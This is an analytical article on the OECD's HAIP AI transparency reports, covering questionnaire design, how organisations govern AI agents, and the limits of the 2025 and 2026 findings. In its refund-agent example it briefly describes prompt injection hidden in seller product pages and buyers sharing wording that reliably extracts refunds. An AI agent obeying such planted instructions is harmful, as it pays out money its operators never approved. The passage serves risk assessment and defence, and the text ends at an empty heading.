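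Question 28 lists eight areas of research and investment. The theme's full title refers to advancing AI safety and mitigating risks to society, but one of the areas is "system performance and outcomes", with accuracy as an example. Every company trying to improve its product does this kind of research. The OECD doesn't ask for budgets or staff numbers, so a laboratory with a large safety department and a start-up that spends a week making its chatbot more accurate could both report research. Only their descriptions in 28A would show the difference.

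Much the same applies to Question 29, where environmental research can include work on computational efficiency. Using less computing power saves both energy and money, so companies have a financial reason to do it even if they aren't concerned about the climate. The energy savings are still real, but ticking this option is weak evidence of a commitment to the environment.

Questions 30 and 31, on AI education and on projects with a public benefit, are the loosest. Teaching people to use a company's own product could count as "user education", and a business in health, transport or education could present its main product as a public benefit. The OECD asks organisations that answer "yes" for examples but doesn't require them. When an organisation gives examples, they are the only part of its answer worth reading closely, because a journalist could follow up a named project with an outside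 partner.

### One answer, three organisations

Microsoft, RATP and the Romanian micro-enterprise MGOIT all filed reports. Organisations this different can truthfully give the same answers about how they identify risks and handle incidents. The table gives hypothetical examples of the practices that four such answers could describe.

| Answer | A developer of large models | A metro operator | A firm with five employees |
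|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming (tick, Question 2) | A permanent team spends weeks trying to get a new model to assist in a cyberattack | Security staff attack a passenger chatbot before it goes live | Two people spend an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot they have bought |
| Use of incident reports to find risks (tick, Question 2) | Analysts search reports from customers and other developers for patterns | Managers review AI faults along with other operating faults | The owner reads the supplier's email notices |
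| Monitoring after deployment (tick, Question 13) | Software flags suspicious use across millions of conversations | Engineers compare a maintenance tool's predictions with the faults that occur | Someone checks a few outputs every week |
| Documented steps after incidents (yes, Question 23) | A database holds severity ratings and an analysis of each cause | Staff add an entry to the operator's existing safety records | A shared spreadsheet has a row for each problem |

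The practice in the right-hand column isn't necessarily the worst. An afternoon of testing may be enough for a firm with one purchased chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, and the Code expects effort in proportion to risk. A large developer with a permanent team could still be doing too little. Reporting only that all three organisations conduct red teaming would hide these differences.

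The OECD's second post describes a micro-enterprise that assesses each AI tool for the other tools and connections it can reach, and for what it "could do without human action". One person could probably do this for a handful of tools in a day, and it seems a very good use of the time. Microsoft, whose models and products reach vastly more people, has an alliance with 18 universities, which is a much larger effort. Each would count once in a total of methods for identifying risks, despite the difference in scale.

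Microsoft regards inconsistent measurement as a major gap in the industry, according to IT Brief Australia, and it took part in the informal task force that developed HAIP 2.0. The new form's metrics fields partly address this gap, but two companies that name the same metric may apply it to different systems.

Readers can also check whether a report is consistent, because the OECD asks about several practices more than once. Questions 4 and 12 both cover rewards for people who find flaws, and Questions 5 and 25 both cover standards. An organisation that ticks root-cause analysis in Question 13 should be able to describe it in Question 23A. A customer or journalist who finds a mismatch can ask the organisation about it. The mismatch doesn't prove that an answer is false, as different departments may have filled in different parts of the form.

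## What the organisations report about AI agents

The second post in the OECD's series, by Russo and Choi, uses the same 31 reports to examine how organisations govern AI agents.

Agents raise different risks from chatbots because they can act. *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, gives the example of updating a database. A chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent with the right access and permissions can make the update itself. Someone may notice an error in the chatbot's explanation before using it, but an error by the agent can damage the database directly.

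Of the 31 organisations that filed reports, 26 (84%) build or deploy AI agents. They report uses that include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces. By comparison, only 20.2% of firms in the OECD countries with data reported using AI of any kind in 2025, according to Excélsior. Adoption has presumably grown since then, but most of the gap must come from which organisations chose to file.

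The figure of 26 also depends on what each organisation counts as an agent. The OECD has written elsewhere that the shared understanding of the term is still evolving, and some ordinary products are borderline. For example, a customer-service bot that looks up orders in a database uses a tool but does very little on its own, so companies might differ on whether to report it as an agent.

### Three counts and their denominators

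Russo and Choi count how many of the organisations with agents reported each of three practices for assessing the risks. For each practice, the table adds the share of all 31 organisations that reported it, and what the share of the 26 would be if one more organisation had reported it.

| Reported practice | Organisations | Share of the 26 with agents | Share of all 31 | Share of the 26 with one more |
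|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% | 65% | 81% |
| A description of how lifecycle risk management covers agents | 16 | 62% | 52% | 65% |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, not only the model | 8 | 31% | 26% | 35% |

Among organisations with agents, 77% report specific practices, and 65% of all reports contain such a practice. The 77% figure is the better guide to how organisations with agents behave. Comparisons with a later study need to use the same denominator, because a change of denominator alone could produce a fall from 77% to 65%.

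Each organisation accounts for almost four percentage points in the third column. If a later study of 26 organisations found 69% instead of 77%, that would be a difference of only two organisations.

The share can also change without any change in safety practices, because it depends on which organisations classify their products as agents. If one of the five organisations without agents decided that its chatbot was an agent, but reported no specific practices for it, the share would fall to 20 of 27, or 74%. If one of the six that have agents but report no such practices decided that its product was only an assistant, the share would rise to 20 of 25, or 80%.

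Percentages are more misleading for smaller groups. In a breakdown by role, each company in a group of five model developers would account for 20 percentage points, so "four of five" would be less misleading than "80%".

The first two counts, 20 and 16, also overlap. Only 26 organisations have agents, so at least ten must have reported both practices. From these counts alone, anywhere from zero to six organisations with agents could have reported neither.

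The form's prompts may explain part of the gap between 20 and 8, and may also help to explain why the second count falls in between. In Question 7A, on lifecycle risk management, the OECD asks organisations to distinguish between types of AI system, such as generative and agentic AI, but only "where relevant". That is a weaker prompt than a tick-box but stronger than no prompt.

### Assessing the whole system

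A developer that assesses only a model checks its responses to prompts, for example whether it gives dangerous instructions or invents facts. The damage an agent could do depends at least as much on what surrounds the model. The eight organisations in Russo and Choi's third count also consider the tools, data and memory available to the agent, the systems it connects to, the workflows it supports and the broader environment.

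A hypothetical agent that handles refunds for an online marketplace shows what each part adds:

- Tools: The agent may only be able to recommend a refund, or it may be able to pay one. If it can pay, the assessment should cover the maximum amount.
- Data and memory: The agent may have access to other customers' records. If it keeps notes between conversations, a false claim by one customer could affect how it treats the next.
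- Connected systems: The agent reads product pages that sellers write. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction there in the hope that the agent will follow it, an attack known as prompt injection.
- Workflow: The finance team may stop checking small refunds because the agent now handles them. Nobody might then notice a long run of wrong payments.
- Environment: Buyers talk to each other. If one of them finds a form of words that reliably produces a refund, thousands may use it within days.

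If the marketplace raised the agent's refund limit from €50 to €5,000 without changing the model, repeating the model's tests should give roughly the same results, although a single mistake could now cost a hundred times as much. Only an assessment that includes the tools would show this increase in risk.

The methods the organisations use for this include threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, how and why), architecture reviews, workflow analysis, and governance processes that examine how the parts interact in practice. Much of this is familiar from ordinary software security. Russo and Choi acknowledge that people, process and technology have long been the basis of risk management, but argue that agents can make the interaction between the three more dynamic and consequential.

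The micro-enterprise mentioned earlier has a simple version of this analysis. It assesses each AI tool for its "agentic surface", including "which connectors and tools it can reach", and for what it could do without a human. Connectors are links to other software, such as an email account or a shared drive. The quoted passage covers tools, connected systems and autonomy but doesn't mention memory or workflow, though a firm with fewer than ten people may not have much workflow to analyse.

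The firm is right to look at what a tool could do rather than what the firm bought it for. Someone might buy an assistant to summarise meetings, then connect it to the office calendar, which also lets it send invitations to clients. An assessment of the intended use would cover the risk of bad summaries but not the risks of sending invitations.

Assessing the whole system does not require access to a model's weights or training data. A company that buys its models can do little about how they were trained, but it can usually choose which tools and accounts to connect. This assessment is therefore arguably the part of the work that such companies are best placed to do, and most of the newcomers among the 31 seem to be such companies. It is a little disappointing that only eight organisations describe assessing the whole system.

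### Unreported and absent practices

The other 18 organisations with agents did not describe an assessment of the whole system. Some of them surely don't carry one out, but others may do so without reporting it.

A large company may leave agents out of its report because its security team reviews them in the same way as all its other software and sees nothing specific to them to write about. Another organisation may regard the details as confidential, and the OECD's rules would then require it to omit them. A third may have only one agent with one harmless tool, which would make a separate assessment excessive. In Question 1A, the OECD also tells organisations only that they "may" describe how they treat agents when they assess severe risks, so one that doesn't has still answered the question.

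*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a good way of recording such missing information. It uses public information to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent, and "Not applicable" when a field was irrelevant to the agent. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information, though developers may have done safety work that they did not publish.

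The same labels suit the OECD's reports quite well. For a question about agents, the five organisations without agents would get "Not applicable". An organisation that ticks "not currently implemented" in Question 14, on controls for agents, would get "None" because it reported this itself. The 18 organisations that did not describe an assessment of the whole system would get "None found".

An unticked box is harder to interpret. Six organisations with agents did not report specific practices for identifying the risks. If they saw the box in Question 2 and left it empty, that is better evidence that they lack such practices than leaving them out of a text field, where nothing prompted them to mention any. But an organisation could also leave the box empty because its general testing already covers agents and it has no specific practice to report.

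If every report is accurate, at least eight of the 26 organisations with agents (31%) assess the whole system. The true number is probably much nearer eight than 26, since organisations that do demanding work usually like to mention it. But some may assess the whole system without reporting it, so the reports don't show that the other 69% fail to do so.

The obvious remedy is to ask the organisations. Staufer and colleagues did this, giving companies four weeks to correct the entries on their agents. Only 23% had responded in any form by publication, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The OECD should have more success, because it can remove organisations from its public list if they don't answer a request for an additional submission. It could also add a tick-box for assessments of the whole system and another for "not currently implemented". These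 would take respondents a few seconds to complete and would settle most of the 18 cases, as far as a self-report can.

### Autonomy and human oversight

Russo and Choi present their findings as a complement to an OECD interview study, *Agentic AI in organisations*, published on 16 September 2026. Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Yuko Harayama, who both worked on the study, summarised its results in the OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work*. The researchers interviewed practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including developers of the most advanced models, companies that use agents, public bodies and academic institutions. As Excélsior points out, the study is exploratory and its sample is not statistically representative. Its findings are therefore no better than the 31 reports for judging how common a practice is.

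None of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. This is only slightly reassuring, because an agent that can spend up to €10,000 without approval still counts as restricted, and few managers would tell an OECD researcher that their agents operate without limits.

The OECD found that practitioners currently use agents mainly for tasks that have enough structure, where people can validate the outcome and the consequences of an error are limited or reversible. Unlike transferring money to a stranger, finding a flaw in code fits this description fairly well, because a programmer can test the proposed fix and undo it.

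Choosing tasks in this way is a safety measure, and perhaps the most effective one available to a small organisation. The questionnaire records it poorly because the box for constraints in Question 14 is too broad. A company that refuses to use agents for anything irreversible could look no more careful than one that only restricts which websites its agents can visit.

Many of the organisations interviewed also use checkpoints. An agent works on its own up to a predefined point, then waits for a person to review or approve the next step. In one of the OECD's examples, an agent in a government department sorts incoming letters and determines which legal provisions apply to a query. If the agent also drafted replies, the department could place a checkpoint after the agent selects the provisions, before the reply is sent, or at both points. With only the later checkpoint, a busy official might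 correct the reply's tone and overlook that it relies on the wrong law.

An organisation could report any of these arrangements as human oversight. Staufer and colleagues draw on a finer scale, which describes an agent's autonomy by whether its user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver can stop a payment before it happens, while an observer may only learn of it from a log. If the OECD asked which role people play for an organisation's most autonomous agent, the answers would be easy to count and would distinguish organisations much better than a yes-or-no question about oversight.

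The interviews and the reports do not cover quite the same technology. In their summary, Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama describe agentic AI as generally consisting of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. Russo and Choi's 26 organisations include any that build or deploy AI agents, so a firm with a single agent could be among them. The part of the reports closest to the interviews' description is a separate tick-box in Question 2 for risks from interactions among agents. Organisations that tick it must also address how they monitor those interactions or assess the risk.

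An interviewer can ask follow-up questions. When a manager mentions human approval, for example, they can ask who approves, what that person sees, and what happens at night. The form contains only the questions its designers thought of in advance, but every organisation answers the same ones, publicly and under its own name. A reader who doubts the count of eight can recount from the reports.

Both methods rely on organisations to describe themselves accurately, which is a particular problem for human oversight. A manager may believe that staff check each of an agent's proposals, while the staff approve hundreds a day, barely reading them. A better test would be to add deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

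## What the analysis of the 2025 reports found

The OECD's only earlier analysis of such reports was *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a working paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito published in September 2025. It covered 20 organisations that had completed the first version of the questionnaire. Nearly all the answers were free text, so Perset and Fialho Esposito read them, grouped the practices by theme and looked for patterns. In the abstract, they call the results "preliminary insights".

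The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post that summarises the paper, lists ten main findings but gives no counts. It attributes practices to "most", "many" or "a small number" of organisations. This is a fair way to summarise 20 essays, since a precise count could suggest that every organisation that didn't mention a practice doesn't follow it. But it makes the findings hard to compare with later percentages. "Most" of 20 organisations could be 11 (55%) or 19 (95%), so if 75% reported the same practice in 2026, readers couldn't tell from the blog post whether it had become more common.

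### Why the paper covers 20 reports

According to the OECD's post of November 2026, the paper analysed all 25 reports published in 2025. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper covers 20 reports and some of the others did not exist yet when it came out.

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, from April 2025, lists 19 organisations (there are 20 entries, but Rakuten appears twice). TELUS Digital had filed by the end of May and is almost certainly the twentieth. Hitachi and Infosys filed later, and Milestone, Amazon and ABEJA filed only after the analysis was published.

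Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 filed again in 2026, but only 14 of those 16 are in the paper. Comparing the published findings of the two rounds therefore means comparing a group of 20 organisations with a group of 31, 17 of which were not in the first group.

### What the 20 organisations reported

The OECD found no common method for assessing risk. Organisations used outside frameworks, including the OECD's own AI Principles and the EU's AI Act, to help classify risks. They also combined numerical measures with expert judgment. Some looked at possible effects on society, and others at the risks of one application. Organisations with highly capable models set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

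Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form and also highlighted the emphasis on EU legislation. That emphasis is striking because only three of the 20 organisations came from the EU, two from Germany and one from Romania. Some American or Japanese companies were evidently preparing for EU rules too, presumably because they sell in the EU.

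Many organisations used AI-assisted tools in testing. A model can write thousands of hostile prompts overnight, far more than a team of people could. But if the testing model has the same blind spot as the model under test, the testing will miss the problem. The OECD's summaries give no results from such tests, so readers can't tell how well the method works.

#### Large firms and society-wide risks

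The OECD (2025) said in a press release about the paper that the big technology companies were generally further ahead, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller organisations focused on risks in their own sectors.

The comparison is weak because it had very few small technology firms to draw on, even if the OECD meant to compare a few giants with everyone else. By the size classes in Bogen and colleagues' table, 15 of the 20 organisations were large. The other five were a Korean school, the German software company KYP.ai and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

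The finding is still plausible, because Google has far more reason than a small privacy consultancy to study effects on whole societies, and far more people to do it. For the same reason, the finding isn't evidence that the smaller organisations managed their own risks badly.

Some of the difference could also come from how much each organisation wrote. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long and Data Privacy and AI's was nine, so Microsoft had room to describe many more practices. But length is a poor guide to an organisation's actual practices. Anthropic's report, for example, was only ten pages long and mostly referred readers to its website.

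#### Safeguards and disclosure

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD post on the first 19 reports, found that all 19 organisations described several layers of safeguards, including secure test environments, fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) and real-time monitoring. This is the only finding that can be directly expressed as a number, but the standard is easy to meet, since a company that filters a chatbot's answers and restricts who can change its settings already has two layers.

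How companies shared information about their models depended on their customers. Companies that serve consumers often published model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it falls short. Companies that sell to other businesses shared such information mainly through contracts, so they would look secretive to anyone who searched only public documents, even if their clients know a great deal. Companies also varied in how much they disclosed about training data. The OECD found thorough documentation for some open-weight models (which anyone can download) and less from some other developers, especially those that sell to businesses.

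Several of the ten findings describe trends. The OECD says investment in AI safety is "growing" and efforts on governance and incidents are "expanding". The evidence for these trends is weak, because there was no earlier round of reports to compare with and the questionnaire did not ask for figures from previous years. The claims probably rest on what organisations wrote about how their own efforts were changing, and companies that were spending less on safety would be unlikely to report it unprompted.

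### What changed between the rounds

A second round of reports should be the way to test these claims, but the OECD rewrote much of the questionnaire between the two rounds. It had good reason to, since participants in 2025 had asked for structured answers, clearer guidance, separate modules for different roles and regular updates for new technology. HAIP 2.0 includes at least some of each. The changes make it easier to compare the 2026 reports with one another, but harder to compare them with the 2025 reports.

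The OECD's portal has a sample report (OECD, 2025) that contains dummy text but keeps the old questions. The table shows some of them next to the questions that replaced them.

| Topic | First version | HAIP 2.0 | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training in risk policies | Open question on whether and how | Same wording, now yes or no plus a text answer | Close |
| Records of steps taken after incidents | Open question on whether and how | Same wording, now yes or no plus a text answer | Close |
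| Insider threats | Whether there is a detection programme, as one of five parts of a single answer | List of measures, including screening and staff training | Weak, because a company with no detection programme can tick training |
| AI tools for testing other AI systems | No specific question, but a natural example in answers on testing | No tick-box of its own | Text answers only |
| AI agents | No question | Several questions and tick-boxes | None |

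The question on staff training is among those that changed least, but almost every company that volunteers to report will answer "yes", so the answers can hardly change. The use of AI-assisted testing, one of the main findings of 2025, could appear to decline in 2026 simply because respondents had a long list of other methods to tick.

The mix of reporting organisations also changed. Three of the 20 in the paper came from the EU (15%), compared with 12 of the 31 in 2026 (39%). That shift alone could explain any increase in references to EU law. Many of the new organisations also sell mainly to businesses, so the share of organisations that publish model cards could fall without any company withdrawing one.

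Differences in organizations' roles add another difficulty. In 2025 every organization answered the same questions, so a deployer had to write something even when it had nothing to report. In 2026 many such answers will be "not applicable".

### Content provenance

Content provenance is a good test because the OECD's 2025 finding was clear and the main question is almost unchanged. Most of the 20 organisations used their policies or product design to tell users that AI was involved. Technical tools such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures were much rarer. Larger firms were piloting them, and adoption elsewhere was limited.

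In both versions, the main question is whether an organisation uses "detection, labeling or watermarking mechanisms" that let users identify AI-generated content. In 2025 this was question 5b, which organisations answered in a blank text box. In HAIP 2.0 it is question 27, where they answer yes, no or "not applicable" and then tick the type of mechanism. The OECD's list of types includes visible labels, so a company that only prints "made with AI" under its pictures can truthfully answer "yes".

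Readers of the 2025 reports could distinguish companies that only inform users from those that use technical tools. A count of "yes" answers in 2026 combines the two groups, so comparing a high share of "yes" answers with the 2025 finding of limited adoption would make it look as if watermarking had spread rapidly.

An example with invented figures shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that none of the 16 organisations that filed in both years changed anything. Five of them put hidden marks in their content, and seven use only visible labels. In 2025, four of those seven described their labels under question 5a, which covers telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and so did not repeat this under 5b. In 2026, all seven tick the box. Of the 15 newcomers, 12 use marks or labels, but only one uses hidden marks.

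| Count (invented figures) | 2025, the 16 | 2026, the same 16 | 2026, all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mark or label, from the main question | 8 (50%) | 12 (75%) | 24 (77%) |
| Hidden marks | 5 (31%) | 5 (31%) | 6 (19%) |

An analyst could calculate from these figures that provenance measures rose from 50% to 77% and hidden marks fell from 31% to 19%, even though no company would have changed its practice. Nearly all of the rise comes from the form, and all of the fall comes from the newcomers.

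In 2025 the OECD asked every organisation how it invests in research on provenance (question 6b). HAIP 2.0 also changes this question, making it a follow-up for organisations that already use provenance mechanisms. A company that funds work on watermarks but hasn't introduced any has no obvious place to report it in that theme, so research could appear to fall even if it hasn't.

Even a real rise could have causes other than the voluntary Code. According to the European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?*, EU rules on marking AI-generated content came into force in August 2026, with a later deadline in December for certain providers. Sixteen of the 31 reports are from the second quarter, before the rules applied. A company that added watermarks in August could have filed in June without mentioning them, while one that filed in September may have added them because the law required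 it. Neither report would show much about the Code's effect.

### What a sound comparison would need

A comparison between the two years would naturally start with the 16 organisations that filed in both, to remove the effect of newcomers. Someone would first have to analyse the 2025 reports from Hitachi and Infosys, which arrived too late to be included in the paper.

The same people should then read both sets of reports using the same written definitions. For hidden marks, the definition might be that a named product adds a watermark or signed metadata to its output. For each report, the readers would record whether the organisation describes doing this, says it doesn't, or doesn't mention it. Comparing the text answers is fairest, because the 2025 reports have no tick-box answers. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a respondent who has just ticked four boxes is likely to remember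 to write about all four items.

With 16 organisations, small changes will mean little. If five of them switched their answers on some practice from "no" to "yes" and none switched the other way, that could be chance. Five switches would all go the same way about 6% of the time if both directions were equally likely. Switches to "yes" are probably more likely, since people tend to report more when they are given a list of boxes to tick.

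The simplest remedy is for the OECD to ask all 16 companies, in one short email, when they introduced any newly reported practices. A company that reports watermarks in 2026 but not in 2025 should be able to find out when it introduced them, and a dated product announcement could confirm the answer. If the practice began before the first report, the change probably came from the form or the person filling it in.

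The OECD could also measure the effect of the tick-boxes directly by asking some randomly chosen new respondents the old open question before they see the boxes. If half as many mention visible labels as later tick them, the boxes probably account for much of any rise in reported use since 2025. A few dozen respondents would give only a rough estimate, but no estimate exists yet.

A comparison of the 16 would still cover only organisations that found reporting worthwhile enough to do twice, and they may have improved faster than those that stopped. Participants might also object to a table of which companies gained or lost a practice, because it would be close to a ranking. In 2025 they strongly opposed any ranking of reports, saying it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. The OECD could publish totals without names, although anyone willing to do the work could rebuild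 the table from the public register.

It would help to keep some questions the same in future rounds. The participants' request for annual updates makes sense for a subject like AI agents, but a new form every year would undermine comparisons between rounds. The OECD could leave the wording and answer format of perhaps a dozen questions unchanged, with hidden marks and visible labels counted separately, and revise the rest as often as it likes.

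## What interviews and surveys show about writing and using the reports

Two studies cover the first round of reports. For one, three academics at Japanese universities interviewed staff who had written them. For the other, researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both in Washington, surveyed a wider group. Both studies contain plenty about why companies report and what the work involves, but little about whether anyone outside the companies uses the reports.

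### Whom the researchers asked

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports on online interviews in April and May 2025 with 11 of the first 19 organisations to file. The OECD published a summary of the interviews on its blog but did not conduct them. Seven of the organisations were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes on each company, usually with one or two people who had drafted its answers. The interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves, not for their employers. Some companies shared a session, which may have made people less candid, and some sessions ended before the researchers had asked all their questions.

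The bigger problem is that all 11 companies interviewed were large, by the size classes in Bogen and colleagues' table. The researchers also approached the other eight organisations in the first group, which included all of its small and medium-sized ones, but had interviewed none of them by late June. The interviews therefore include no first-hand accounts from the kind of organisation HAIP 2.0 was meant to attract. They also leave out customers, investors and companies that chose not to report.

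The interviewers also had ties to the reporting effort. Arisa Ema, who led the work, had personally invited the Japanese company ABEJA to take part, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), an account of an event for reporting companies. But the researchers were open about complaints, including objections to their own idea of ranking the reports. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025.

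For the Washington study, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses and held follow-up interviews, but did not say how many. They also sought out people who knew little about the Reporting Framework, organisations that had observed or advised on its development, and organisations that knew of it but had not filed a report. This is better than asking only participants. But they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent any particular population. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation.

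The study gives almost no survey totals. It combines findings from the reports, the survey and the interviews, so readers often can't tell how many people made a given complaint. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports in 2025, are donors to Brookings, and one of the authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The authors state that donations did not influence their findings, and their criticisms are fairly blunt.

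### Why companies take part

Ema and colleagues found that companies wrote for five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own staff. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD. Others hoped to influence future rules, or to give business customers details to help them choose a supplier.

At the event in Tokyo in November 2025, eight companies each had a minute to explain their participation. NEC's representative expected Japanese policy to follow the international discussions and wanted industry to have a say early. NEC also wanted a common format it could use in several countries. Preferred Networks, a Japanese model developer much smaller than Google or OpenAI, described reporting as a way into a discussion that big companies dominate. Its account appears in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)*, a guide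 for companies by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025).

Several of these motives don't require anyone to read the report. A company that wants to influence policy benefits mainly from joining the discussions, and one that wants recognition from the OECD gets some of it by appearing on the list.

### What the work costs

Neither study reports how many hours or how much money companies spent preparing their reports. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) found that the effort depended on what a company had already written down. Some interviewees mostly rearranged public information, while others had to collect new information and prepare extra documents. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. The paper also notes that preparation clashed with the end of Japan's fiscal year in March.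 Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's communications ministry, said at the Tokyo event that having to write in English was a considerable burden.

Fujitsu's coordinator, Momoko Hosono, had to bring together research teams, overseas offices and the departments for ethics, quality and security to prepare the company's report, and these groups disagreed about what mattered most. KDDI's coordinator, Koichi Takagi, replaced "your organization" with the company's name in each question and had generative AI tools such as ChatGPT draft the answers from public sources. The drafts took seconds, and staff then checked and adjusted them.

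KDDI's method is sensible, and it shows how little work a report can take. But if a chatbot can draft the answers from a company's public documents, a customer could use the same chatbot to produce similar answers. Those answers would lack the company's checks and signature, which may be the most valuable things the report adds.

Unclear questions added to the work. Many interviewees were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. ABEJA's Naohiro Furukawa singled out the terms "tier" and "unreasonable risk", the second of which is still in HAIP 2.0.

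The best evidence on small firms comes from Bogen and colleagues, who heard that the freedom to decide what to include could put companies off, because deciding takes time and some knowledge of policy. Firms that build on another company's model may also have to answer questions about data or safeguards that only their supplier understands. Tick-boxes make it easier to decide what to include, but they can't give a small firm information that its supplier hasn't shared.

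### What changed inside the companies

Participants in both the interviews and the OECD's own consultations mentioned better coordination between departments as a benefit. The most specific accounts come from the Tokyo event and the handbook:

- Rakuten found that it could extend many of its existing IT controls to AI.
- ABEJA's Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone since 2020, noticed things he had previously overlooked.
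- SoftBank reported better staff education on AI ethics and more refined rules for using generative AI.
- Microsoft set up processes that it can reuse for other transparency reports.

Of these, only SoftBank's clearly involves a change in rules. None of the four companies named a product it had delayed, a test it had added or a risk it had found because of the questionnaire. Some may have had such examples but left them out of a one-minute talk. But they were speaking at a government-backed event that promoted reporting, so they had good reason to mention a striking example.

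In the appendix to their study of the Washington survey, Bogen and colleagues list a question on whether completing the report had encouraged changes to the organisation's policies, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the answers. They don't give the results, and only describe the process as useful for finding gaps, clarifying responsibilities and bringing existing policies together.

These benefits may not make the public report any more useful. A company could get most of them by completing the questionnaire without publishing its answers. Publication probably makes people take the exercise more seriously, but neither study tested this.

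### Who reads the reports

The clearest evidence of readership is among other reporting companies. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees had read the published reports and remarked that the level of detail varied a lot. A few suggested a page limit because long reports were hard to read. Researchers and the OECD also read the reports.

Preferred Networks said that taking part had earned it more trust from clients, and its sales staff now have organised material for explaining how the company governs AI. This is the best example of commercial use, though it comes from the seller. The handbook describes the reports as initial material for checking a supplier, with more detailed information to be shared later if the relationship becomes serious.

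NTT's Muneki Nemoto told the Tokyo audience that the company was getting more inquiries from institutional investors in Japan and abroad, and more requests for advice from global companies. He linked this to NTT's presentations and other publicity, so the investors may have heard a talk rather than read a report. One anonymous interviewee thought investors would be a strong incentive if they came to value the Reporting Framework, which suggests that most didn't yet.

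Iida recalled that an OECD meeting in Paris had praised the growing number of Japanese participants. This praise shows policymakers' interest in who files reports, but not in what companies write in them. Bogen and colleagues recommended giving developers a clearer idea of whether and how policymakers might use their answers, which suggests that at least some developers didn't know.

Awareness of the Reporting Framework was generally low. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of it but did not know it in detail. Awareness was probably lower still among AI professionals as a whole, because people who answer a survey on this subject are more likely to have heard of the framework. In June 2026, Alliancy still described the Code as little known and the first year's 25 reports as a modest result.

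Low readership weakens the main check on accuracy, because people can't detect false claims in reports they haven't read. The OECD does not verify answers, so Ema and colleagues looked to journalists, academics, civil society and the market to detect false claims, and to authorities and courts to act against deceptive reports.

### The main criticisms

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Many did not distinguish between existing practices and those they were planning or piloting. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. For example, when asked about privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they removed personal details from training data.

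The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated mainly on models. A reader might therefore compare one company's tests of its best-known model with another's general policy for hundreds of products, and the first company could look more careful simply because its report had a narrower subject.

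Some developers of large general-purpose models gave less detailed information, even though they had the most capacity to answer in detail. They relied on links to documents they had published themselves. Companies under heavy scrutiny may prefer to control their wording in one place, or they may simply find it tedious to copy a long safety document into a form. Either way, readers have to do more work to compare companies. Some small firms mixed useful answers with promotion of their own services.

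### What the OECD adopted

The study came out in January 2026, four months before HAIP 2.0. The table compares its main proposals with the new form and rules.

| Proposal by Bogen and colleagues | HAIP 2.0 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Match questions to an organisation's role | Recommended questions for model developers, application developers and deployers | Yes |
| Mix structured and open questions | Tick-boxes with text fields | Yes |
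| Ask who can make decisions about serious risks | Questions on deployment authority and final accountability | Yes |
| Separate current practices from plans | Possible in a few answers, such as those on agents | Partly |
| Keep a stable core and update the rest | Same seven themes, but many new questions | Partly |
| Add quantitative measurements | Fields for naming metrics, but not for results | No |
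| Show which parts of a report outsiders have audited | Boxes for outside tests of AI systems, not for audits of the answers | No |
| Offer a separate, lighter form | One shorter form for everyone | No |
| Open reporting to all countries that support the HAIP | Same eligibility rules as before | No |
| Tie updates to major changes or incidents | Annual renewal, with extra requests possible | No |

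This study can't be the only reason for the OECD's first two changes, because participants had already asked for both in 2025. In the handbook, Microsoft had proposed separate modules for almost exactly the three roles that the OECD chose.

HAIP 2.0 left out the proposals on measurements and audits, which would have done the most to help outsiders judge whether a safeguard works. The omission is defensible because audits might belong in a separate scheme, as Ema and colleagues argued, and a demand for test results could drive away the small firms that the OECD wants to attract. Even so, HAIP 2.0 has made companies' claims easier to compare but not much easier to check.

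The eligibility rule is harder to defend. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments support the HAIP but whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. They were unsure about three of the 13, which are EU members. Admitting these organisations would add little work for the OECD, since it doesn't check the substance of the answers.

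### Is reporting a competitive advantage?

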